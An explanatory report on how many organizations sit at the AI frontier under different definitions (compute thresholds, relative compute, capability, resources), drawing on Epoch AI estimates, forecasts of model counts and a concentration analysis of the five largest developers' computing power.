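# How many organizations sit at the AI frontier and how concentrated frontier development is

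## What is the AI frontier, and why does the number of developers there matter?

Frontier AI development is the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few organizations do it, because training such a model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, a lot of electricity and hundreds of millions of dollars. Most companies that sell AI products build on a model that someone else trained.

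One argument about AI risk is that only a few organizations can build the most dangerous systems, so correcting those few would prevent the harm. "Correction" here means any change, voluntary or imposed, that makes a developer stop or fix dangerous development or deployment, whether through a chief executive's decision, a law or a treaty. If the argument is right, persuading or compelling perhaps half a dozen companies to change would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. Otherwise, somebody else could still cause the harm even if all those companies behaved well.

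Some policy already targets a small number of companies. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The same month, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on frontier companies to coordinate their pace, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

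For an example of where the number of developers enters a full argument about AI risk, take Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the case for worry into six premises. The fourth holds that some deployed AI systems will seek power over people in harmful ways, and someone who thinks a handful of companies will control all such deployments could hope to break the chain there. Carlsmith does not take that way out: once some actors can build such systems, more will become able to over time unless somebody works to prevent it. (Carlsmith also uses the word "correction", but for stopping a misbehaving AI system, not a developer.)

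Carlsmith argues that the number matters because some of the actors will be careless, overconfident or unusually tolerant of risk, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. For illustration, suppose each of *n* developers independently has a 5% chance of releasing a catastrophic system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 23% for five developers and 79% for thirty. The 5% is arbitrary, and independence is a strong assumption. If making AI safe is easy for everyone or hard for everyone, developers will tend to succeed or fail together, and the number matters less. Competition makes the number matter more, since a developer with rivals close behind has a reason to cut corners.

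### Training, computing power and who supplies it

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and it needs the same sort of chips. Much of the public data on this subject comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Most of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments, and only a minority went to final training runs. A developer therefore needs far more hardware than the final training run of its best-known model requires.

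Two units come up constantly, and they measure different things.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard language model, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times as much, for Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Many developers no longer publish the details needed for this calculation, so Epoch estimates compute from their models' test scores instead. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

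H100-equivalents (H100e) measure the size of a fleet of chips. One H100e is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at its rated speed. To convert other chips, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Unlike FLOP, which measures the computation used in a job already done, H100e measures how much a developer could do per day from now on.

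Once training ends, the developer chooses who gets the weights. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host, either of which can monitor use, add restrictions or switch the model off. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies, so problems are much harder to correct after release.

Three kinds of company help produce an AI model. Developers train it, cloud providers rent out the data centers, and chip makers supply the processors. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave. The main chip suppliers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, the five that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers. The roles overlap a good deal. Google designs chips, rents out data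 centers and owns a leading developer, Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI, a developer called xAI before SpaceX bought it, now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

The overlap matters because a correction does not have to be applied to the developer. Some parts of the supply chain further up are more concentrated than development itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that many steps have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under international export control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

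### Four meanings of "at the frontier"

Informed people give very different accounts of how many actors are at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful" of companies and labs. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The newsletter mtslive says in *America First* that only one country can produce a frontier model. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people use "frontier" in at least four senses, each of which gives a different list.

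The simplest way to define the frontier is with a fixed compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration chose 10²⁶ for its framework on the export of AI technology. A fixed threshold is useful to regulators because it is public and developers can work out before training whether a planned model will cross it. But the compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional projects eventually covers ordinary ones.

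Other definitions use a threshold that rises with the compute of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a model as near the largest run if it used more than a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call this kind of threshold "frontier-connected". They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, but a steady 14 to 16 a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the largest run's compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a model that sets the record falls below the threshold after roughly a year and a half. The count stays low partly because former record-holders keep dropping out of it, even though they are as capable as before.

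Aramco, the Saudi oil company, meets the fixed threshold but not the relative one. Epoch's mid-2025 list puts its Metabrain model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European line. Grok-3, the largest model on the list, used about 42 times as much, so Metabrain fell well short of the tenth that the relative threshold requires. Epoch marks the Metabrain figure as low-precision, and if it is slightly too high, the model falls under the European line as well. A count based on that line would therefore include, on Epoch's estimate, a company that few people worried about catastrophic AI have in mind.

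A variant of the relative definition ranks models, and the cut-off varies. Epoch AI has used the label "frontier" both for models that were in the top five by training compute when they came out and, in *Data on AI Models*, for models in the top ten. Either cut-off is reasonable, but a ranking doesn't help judge whether the field is crowded, because a top ten always has ten places.

A third meaning is based on what models can do instead of compute. A developer is at the frontier in this sense if its lag is no more than some number of months, where lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and the developer reaching the same level. Compute is a useful but loose proxy for capability. Training methods improve, so a later model can match an earlier one with less compute. Some models also gain ability by working through a problem at length before answering, which uses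 computing power at inference that isn't counted in training compute. For that reason, Epoch does not infer training compute from test scores for these "reasoning" models. Lag is also an imperfect measure because it depends on the test. A developer may be close behind in coding and far behind in biology, and the number of months that counts as "close" is a matter of judgment.

Under the last meaning, the frontier consists of the developers with the resources to train the next leading model. Epoch believes that the five developers with the most computing power in 2025–2026 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Developers can have these resources without owning them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. DeepMind cannot use all of its parent company's computing power, because Google rents much of it to other firms or uses it for other products.

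Chinese developers show that a lab can be much closer to the leaders in capability than in resources. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic described democracies as having a substantial lead in compute while Chinese labs were "not far behind" in model intelligence. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with those labs and has lobbied for export controls against them. Still, Epoch's use of "frontier developers" allows for the same pattern, since in principle it covers both the best-resourced developers and poorer ones with competitive models, including the leading Chinese labs.

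Capability is the most important definition of the frontier for the argument about correcting a few developers, because a dangerous model is dangerous whatever it cost to train. Resources are the next most important, because they affect who could build a more dangerous model. Compute thresholds are stand-ins for both, and laws use them because they are easier to check. But a short list of developers above some threshold does not show that only a few developers can do harm.

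### What the claim depends on

The claim rests on three facts, the most obvious being the number of actors able to build a dangerous system. Kumar and Manning offer a quick way to set an upper limit on the number of developers able to train at the largest scale. If a year's largest training run used half of all the compute that went into released models, at most two developers could have trained at that scale. In the data they use, GPT-3 took 46% of the total in 2020 and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022, which raises the limit from two to six. The number able to build a dangerous system could be larger, depending on how capable a system must be to be dangerous.

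The effect of a pause by the leading developers also depends on how far behind the others are. If the leaders stop just short of a dangerous level and everyone else carries on as before, the followers will reach that level after roughly the length of the lag, so a six-month lag gives people about six months. That may be valuable if they use the time to make the systems safer, but it only postpones the harm. A pause could have a larger effect if followers depend on the leaders. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and mtslive suggests that if Chinese progress comes largely from distilling American models, slowing the American companies might slow everyone. The author calls this speculation and asks for a measurement of how much of each non-American release derives from public American models, which nobody has yet.

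People inside the leading companies do not generally expect that correcting one company, or one country's companies, would be enough. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) starts with commitments by single companies, then adds coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

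It also matters how fast the number of actors and the lag are changing, because a law or treaty takes years to negotiate and a count that was right at the start may be wrong by the time anyone enforces it. Rising costs could keep the group small. By Epoch's figures, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, a pace few newcomers can match. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues instead that if each further increase in compute brings a smaller gain in capability, the leaders' extra spending will give them less and less of an advantage, and developers with modest budgets will end up with models nearly as good. Restricting the largest training runs would then do little to keep strong AI limited to a few developers.

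## How many organizations have trained frontier-scale models?

The best public list of large training runs comes from Epoch AI. By mid-2025 its researchers had found 33 publicly disclosed models that they estimated took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the level at which the European Union's extra duties begin. Twelve developers made them:

| Developer | Models on the list | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
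|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (Claude Opus 4) |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (Grok-3) |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ (Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training) |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ (GLM-4-Plus) |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (Mistral Large 2) |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ (Inflection-2) |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ (Doubao-pro) |
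| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ (Nemotron-4 340B) |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ (Pangu Ultra) |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ (Metabrain) |

Seven of the twelve developers are American, three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), one is French (Mistral) and one is Saudi (Aramco). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, because it could judge only that they had probably passed the threshold. Those two companies' largest training runs may therefore be bigger than the table shows. Three of the 33 models are video generators, but excluding them would still leave twelve developers.

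Epoch AI searched the recent releases of seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It then looked for other candidates on test leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models, and among the most-downloaded large open models. Microsoft has no model on the list, despite its huge data centers. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers with very widely used open-weight models, have none either. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a little under the threshold.

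The count of twelve organizations could be too low. Epoch AI believes 22 other models, including the video generators Kling and Seedance, were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it can't confidently rule out that they reached that threshold. The count also excludes any models that developers never disclosed.

Twelve is more likely too high than too low as a count of organizations at the frontier now, because a developer that passed the threshold once stays on the list even if it no longer trains large models. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection never exceeded the threshold by more than about 10%. Raising it to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, would remove those three and Nvidia, leaving eight.

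### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how its researchers work out training compute that a developer has not published.

If they know the hardware, they multiply the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieved, typically 30–50% for large runs. For example, OpenAI wrote that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to running 2,500 V100s (an older Nvidia chip) for one day. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at peak. At 30% utilization, the total is 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

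When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Each parameter needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, as a token passes forward through the model, and about four more to work out how to adjust it. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, only the active parameters count.

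Sometimes a developer discloses only a model's training cost. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI inferred from this that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

If a developer reveals nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it plots the scores of models with known compute, fits an S-shaped curve, and uses the curve to find the compute that would usually produce the new model's score. It then takes the median across tests. On models with known compute, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but the error varies widely. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2 was nearly right, while the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

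Estimating training compute from test scores has two drawbacks for counting developers. A model can get onto the compute list by doing well on tests, which makes it partly a list of capable models. The estimates also tend to be too high for newer models, because better training methods produce the same score with fewer operations. For that reason, Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It still included the model, judging from its performance and Google's resources that it had probably crossed the compute threshold.

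The estimates are least precise for some of the most important developers. Epoch AI gives compute figures for 25 of the 33 models and rates nine of those figures as high-precision, but none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Those three have almost certainly passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but outsiders know much less about how far they have exceeded it.

### Who has passed 10²⁶ FLOP?

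Only two developers on the mid-2025 list, xAI and Anthropic, have a model estimated to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and only xAI's estimate is firm. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true number was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so that model may not have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

A relative threshold of one tenth of Grok-3's compute gives a slightly longer list of five developers: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Epoch AI tracks the computing power of the same five as the leading developers. But among models with compute figures, Google's and Meta's largest exceeded the threshold by only about 10%, and Meta's was still in training. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus fell about 20% below the threshold, but the estimate of its compute could easily be wrong by more than that. Five is a good guess, though four or six would also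 fit the data.

Later in 2025, xAI's Grok 4 set the record for known training compute, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It held the record in September 2025, when forecasters began answering the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question about whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. A summary that Epoch AI updated in July 2026 or later still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run.

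Some organization may have beaten that record without disclosing it. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ FLOP to train Mythos, a new and much more capable generation of its models. *My picture of the present in AI* calculates a similar figure, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, for Mythos and for Spud, an OpenAI model of the same generation. It assumes 200,000 H100s, each with a peak rate of 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, running for three months at 40% of peak. The formula is the same as for iGPT-L, but the number of chips and the duration are both guesses.

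Anthropic has since said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute it uses. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some took much less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of the models below that threshold pushed the frontier of capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that McCandlish's figure covers post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

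"Most" allows for exceptions, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Mythos and the related Fable models could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had earlier guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series and now thinks several of those models were below 10²⁶, which would make the original guess at least three times too high for them. Number formats may explain part of the error. Chips typically do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but both count equally toward total FLOP, so an outsider who assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of two even with the right chips and dates.

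The disclosure is surprising given Anthropic's earlier statement. In early 2025, the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nearly two years later, most of its new models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

OpenAI also made a leading model, GPT-5, with less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, although OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, even though xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model. Passing 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore neither necessary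 nor sufficient for a developer to lead.

The hardware for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is no longer especially scarce, which weakens the case for treating the very short list of developers above that threshold as the list of developers to correct. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could do that many runs in a month. Twenty GPT-4-scale runs total about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer with a quarter of that data center could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in a month. Knowing how to use that compute to produce a frontier model would be harder. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and finding those takes many experiments that are not counted in the final run's compute.

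### Forecasts of how many models will cross the line

Two forecasts from spring 2025 tried to work out how fast the number of large models would grow.

Kumar and Manning started from the total compute going into AI. They assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of another forecaster's annual rate of 3.4-fold and the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest went to inference, experiments and other uses.

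Kumar and Manning then set the size of each year's largest run as a fraction of that year's training compute, called the largest model share. The remaining compute goes to smaller models following the historical pattern, in which models ten times as large get roughly ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini Ultra, took 90% of the compute. The program fills each size bracket with randomly drawn models until the compute runs out. They ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

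The largest model share is the part of the forecast most relevant to concentration, because it limits how many developers could have trained at the largest scale. The limit is two developers at a share of 50% and twenty at 5%. Historically, the share has shown no clear trend. It fell from 46% in 2020 to 15% in 2022, rose to 37% in 2023, and dropped to about 10% in 2024, which moved the limit from two to six, back to two, and then up to ten. The limit is not strict, since a developer could shift chips from serving customers to training.

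For the years ahead, Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5% and 50% and gave more weight to low values, because they expected more developers to start training models at the largest scale. They cited xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. Of the three, only xAI had a model within a factor of ten of the largest on the mid-2025 list.

Their median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, the median is 81, with an interval of 45 to 148. When they used the method to reproduce the counts for 2020–2023, every actual count fell inside the interval, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023.

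Epoch AI began at the other end, with the largest training run. It projected the run's compute from how much money a developer would invest in the hardware, how much performance each dollar would buy and how long training would last. It then spread a growing number of notable models below that maximum, following the historical distribution. The two forecasts for models above 10²⁶ FLOP start close together and then separate:

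| Date | Kumar and Manning: median (90% interval) | Epoch AI: median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| Start of 2027 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| Start of 2028 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| Start of 2029 | 81 (45–148) | no figure given |
| Start of 2030 | outside the forecast | over 200 |

Epoch AI also ran a conservative and an aggressive scenario. In the conservative one, investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up, which gives about 10 models for the start of 2027 and 61 for 2030. In the aggressive one, investment booms and spreads more widely, which gives about 80 models for the start of 2027 and 528 for 2030.

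Both forecasts change greatly if the threshold is set relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect a steady 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, while in Epoch AI's median scenario the number rises slowly to 11 a year by 2030.

The forecast stays at 14 to 16 models because it assumes that concentration will remain within its historical range, so it isn't evidence that the frontier will stay small. In the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning use, the largest run takes about 16% of training compute. Models within a factor of ten of it take 90%, and if their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they average about 40% of the largest. The number of such models is then 0.9 / (0.16 × 0.4), or about 14. This calculation doesn't depend on total compute, so the answer is the same every year however fast the industry grows. The uncertainty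 is also large. The 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35, and Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 run from 3 to 56.

Neither forecast includes the number of developers, which Epoch AI lists as future work. The mid-2025 list has a little under three models per developer. At that ratio, 14 to 16 models a year would mean five or six developers, close to the five that met the relative threshold in mid-2025. This conversion is rough because the leading developers release more models than the others.

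The median forecasts imply 24 to 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, but so far the only ones with published estimates are Grok-3, Grok 4 and possibly Claude Opus 4. Secrecy must explain part of the gap, since Google and OpenAI have not disclosed the compute of their recent models, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of the shortfall is real. Both forecasts assume that growing compute budgets turn into larger training runs at about the historical rate, which leaves little room for developers to use the extra compute for experiments and better algorithms instead. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. That average could hide a recent slowdown, especially if developers keep the relevant figures secret.

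### Counting by capability

Counting organizations by what their models can do avoids the problem of secret training runs, but it requires choosing a minimum level of capability.

By the strictest cut-off, there are two. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on its capability index, which combines many test results into one score. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, gives a looser count of four "substantive" providers of closed models, compared with a far more crowded field of open-weight developers. Lambert builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and knows the market well, but makes the count in passing, without a formal test. The essay does not name the four, though it elsewhere calls Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the top three American labs.

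Another ranking shows how much the cut-off matters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, the top four models on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis were closed and the next four had open weights. A cut-off after the fourth model would leave only closed developers at the frontier, but the best open model was three points behind the leader, so a slightly lower cut-off would include open-weight developers. Lambert warns that such averages can overstate how capable open models are, because public tests are easier to train for than the abilities that customers pay for.

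Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, may soon provide a better comparison than estimates of training compute. OpenAI published its models' loss in November 2026, and Anthropic did the same in December. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share this kind of data. It would let outsiders compare models without guessing how many operations went into training them. However, loss doesn't capture what a model learns in post-training, and too few companies publish it yet to count how many have trained frontier-scale models.

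The counts of developers range from two to twelve, depending on the definition:

| Meaning of "at the frontier" | Developers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Has trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | 12, on Epoch AI's estimates | Mid-2025 |
| Has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 on published estimates: xAI, and less certainly Anthropic | Mid-2025 |
| Has a model above a tenth of the largest run's compute | 5, give or take one | Mid-2025 |
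| Has the most computing power | 5 that Epoch AI tracks | 2025–2026 |
| Is a substantive provider of closed models | 4, by Lambert's count | February 2026 |
| Has one of the top two models on a capability index | 2: Anthropic and OpenAI | November 2026 |

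## How much of the world's AI computing power do the largest developers use?

At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power had about 6.1 million H100e between them, probably less than half of the world's supply. In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate for each developer, covering all the chips available to it for research, training and serving users:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
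|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's figures for its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip fleet and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip fleet and a guess at the lab's share |
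| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's statements about its data centers |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so DeepMind may have been first. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI and thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that all five are American partly because its researchers started with the companies they knew best. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, but Epoch AI knows little about how much computing power they use for this.

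### How Epoch AI made the estimates

Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they use, so Epoch AI's researchers estimate their computing power from electricity, spending and data centers. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate calculation for each developer. The researchers run each calculation many times with different plausible inputs, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

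OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a short delay for installation. Epoch AI then divides the added power by what each type of chip draws to get the number of chips, which works out to roughly 900 H100e per megawatt.

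The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 GW figure covers only computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it covers only the equipment. If it covers whole buildings, OpenAI had less computing power than the table shows. But a second method, based on spending, gives nearly the same answer. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year.

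Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look small, and Epoch AI widens its uncertainty interval to allow for error. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's power, and they deliver less computing per megawatt than its other chips. The average across all its chips is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e.

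Other evidence on Anthropic is mixed. One Amazon campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, alone had about 470,000 H100e, so a total above a million is plausible. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, even though it had about three quarters as much power, according to OpenAI's memo. Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, or many may have arrived late in the year.

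SpaceXAI's estimate is the firmest because SpaceX has said a lot about Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its data centers near Memphis. Epoch AI counts 554,000 H100e there at the end of 2025 and adds about 61,000 for other sites and rented chips. (The model run in the documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000, because it allows for part of Colossus 2's second phase having opened early.)

The Google and Meta figures are the least certain, because neither company says how much of its computing power goes to its AI lab. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its chief financial officer has said that around half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%.

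The evidence on how much computing power DeepMind uses is hard to reconcile. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's computing capacity. If the cloud business used half of the total, little would be left for consumer products, search and advertising. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion of expenses in a category that consists mostly of shared AI research, and OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year. The two research efforts may therefore have been similar in size, but Alphabet's category includes staff, legal and other costs as well as chips.

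Meta had about 1.7 million H100e in operation and used many of them to choose which posts and advertisements people see. In early 2025, Meta said most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but it then began hiring heavily for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab used 52% of the company's computing power, with a range of 33% to 81%, and calls the estimate "vibe-sy". Epoch AI also adds about 90,000 H100e for chips that Meta may have been renting.

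The totals also depend on which chips Epoch AI counts. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, and Epoch AI probably leaves these out. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter. Epoch AI does count the chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them. Those chips made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total in 2025.

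### How concentrated is computing power among the five?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all actors. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 1/*n* for *n* equal actors. Squaring gives large actors more weight, so the index rises as the shares become less equal.

The five developers' shares of their combined 6.1 million H100e are about 28.4%, 25.8%, 19.4%, 16.3% and 10.0%. The index is therefore:

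0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² ≈ 0.22

The inverse of the index is the effective number, the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same concentration. Here it is 1/0.22, or about 4.5, so no developer dominates the group, and treating the five as equals would be only slightly misleading.

This result doesn't depend much on the guesses about Google and Meta. With DeepMind at the top of its interval and Meta's lab at the bottom, the effective number falls only to 3.8. The effective number also barely changed during 2025, even though the five developers' combined computing power grew about fourfold. Epoch AI's rougher estimates for the end of 2024 give about 4.6.

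However, an index calculated on five developers cannot give an effective number above five. It measures how evenly computing power is split among them, not how much everyone else has.

### The five developers' share of the world total

In May 2026, Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that the five together used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but some were still in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. About 16 million H100e were running if chips typically go into use one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters.

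Applying those totals to the September estimates gives:

| World total (H100e) | Assumption | Share used by the five | Effective number of users, if all others are tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Two-quarter delay | 51% | 17 |
| 16 million | One-quarter delay | 38% | 31 |
| 20 million | Every chip sold is running | 31% | 48 |

The first row combines two different assumptions about delay, which is why it seems to contradict the claim that the five used less than half. Epoch AI's figures for DeepMind and Meta assume a typical delay of about one quarter. With a two-quarter delay, fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would also have been running, and the five's share would be about 47%. The last row understates the share because it compares chips in use with all chips sold. The best single figure is therefore a little under 40%. If every developer's estimate were at the top of its interval,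 which is unlikely, the five would have used 55% of 16 million.

The effective numbers in the table are upper limits, because some of the other users are large, but they still show how much the choice of denominator matters. The effective number is 4.5 when only the five fleets are included and perhaps 20 or 30 when all users are. The lower number is suited to judging how evenly the leading developers are matched, while the higher one is more relevant to whether anyone else has enough chips to replace them.

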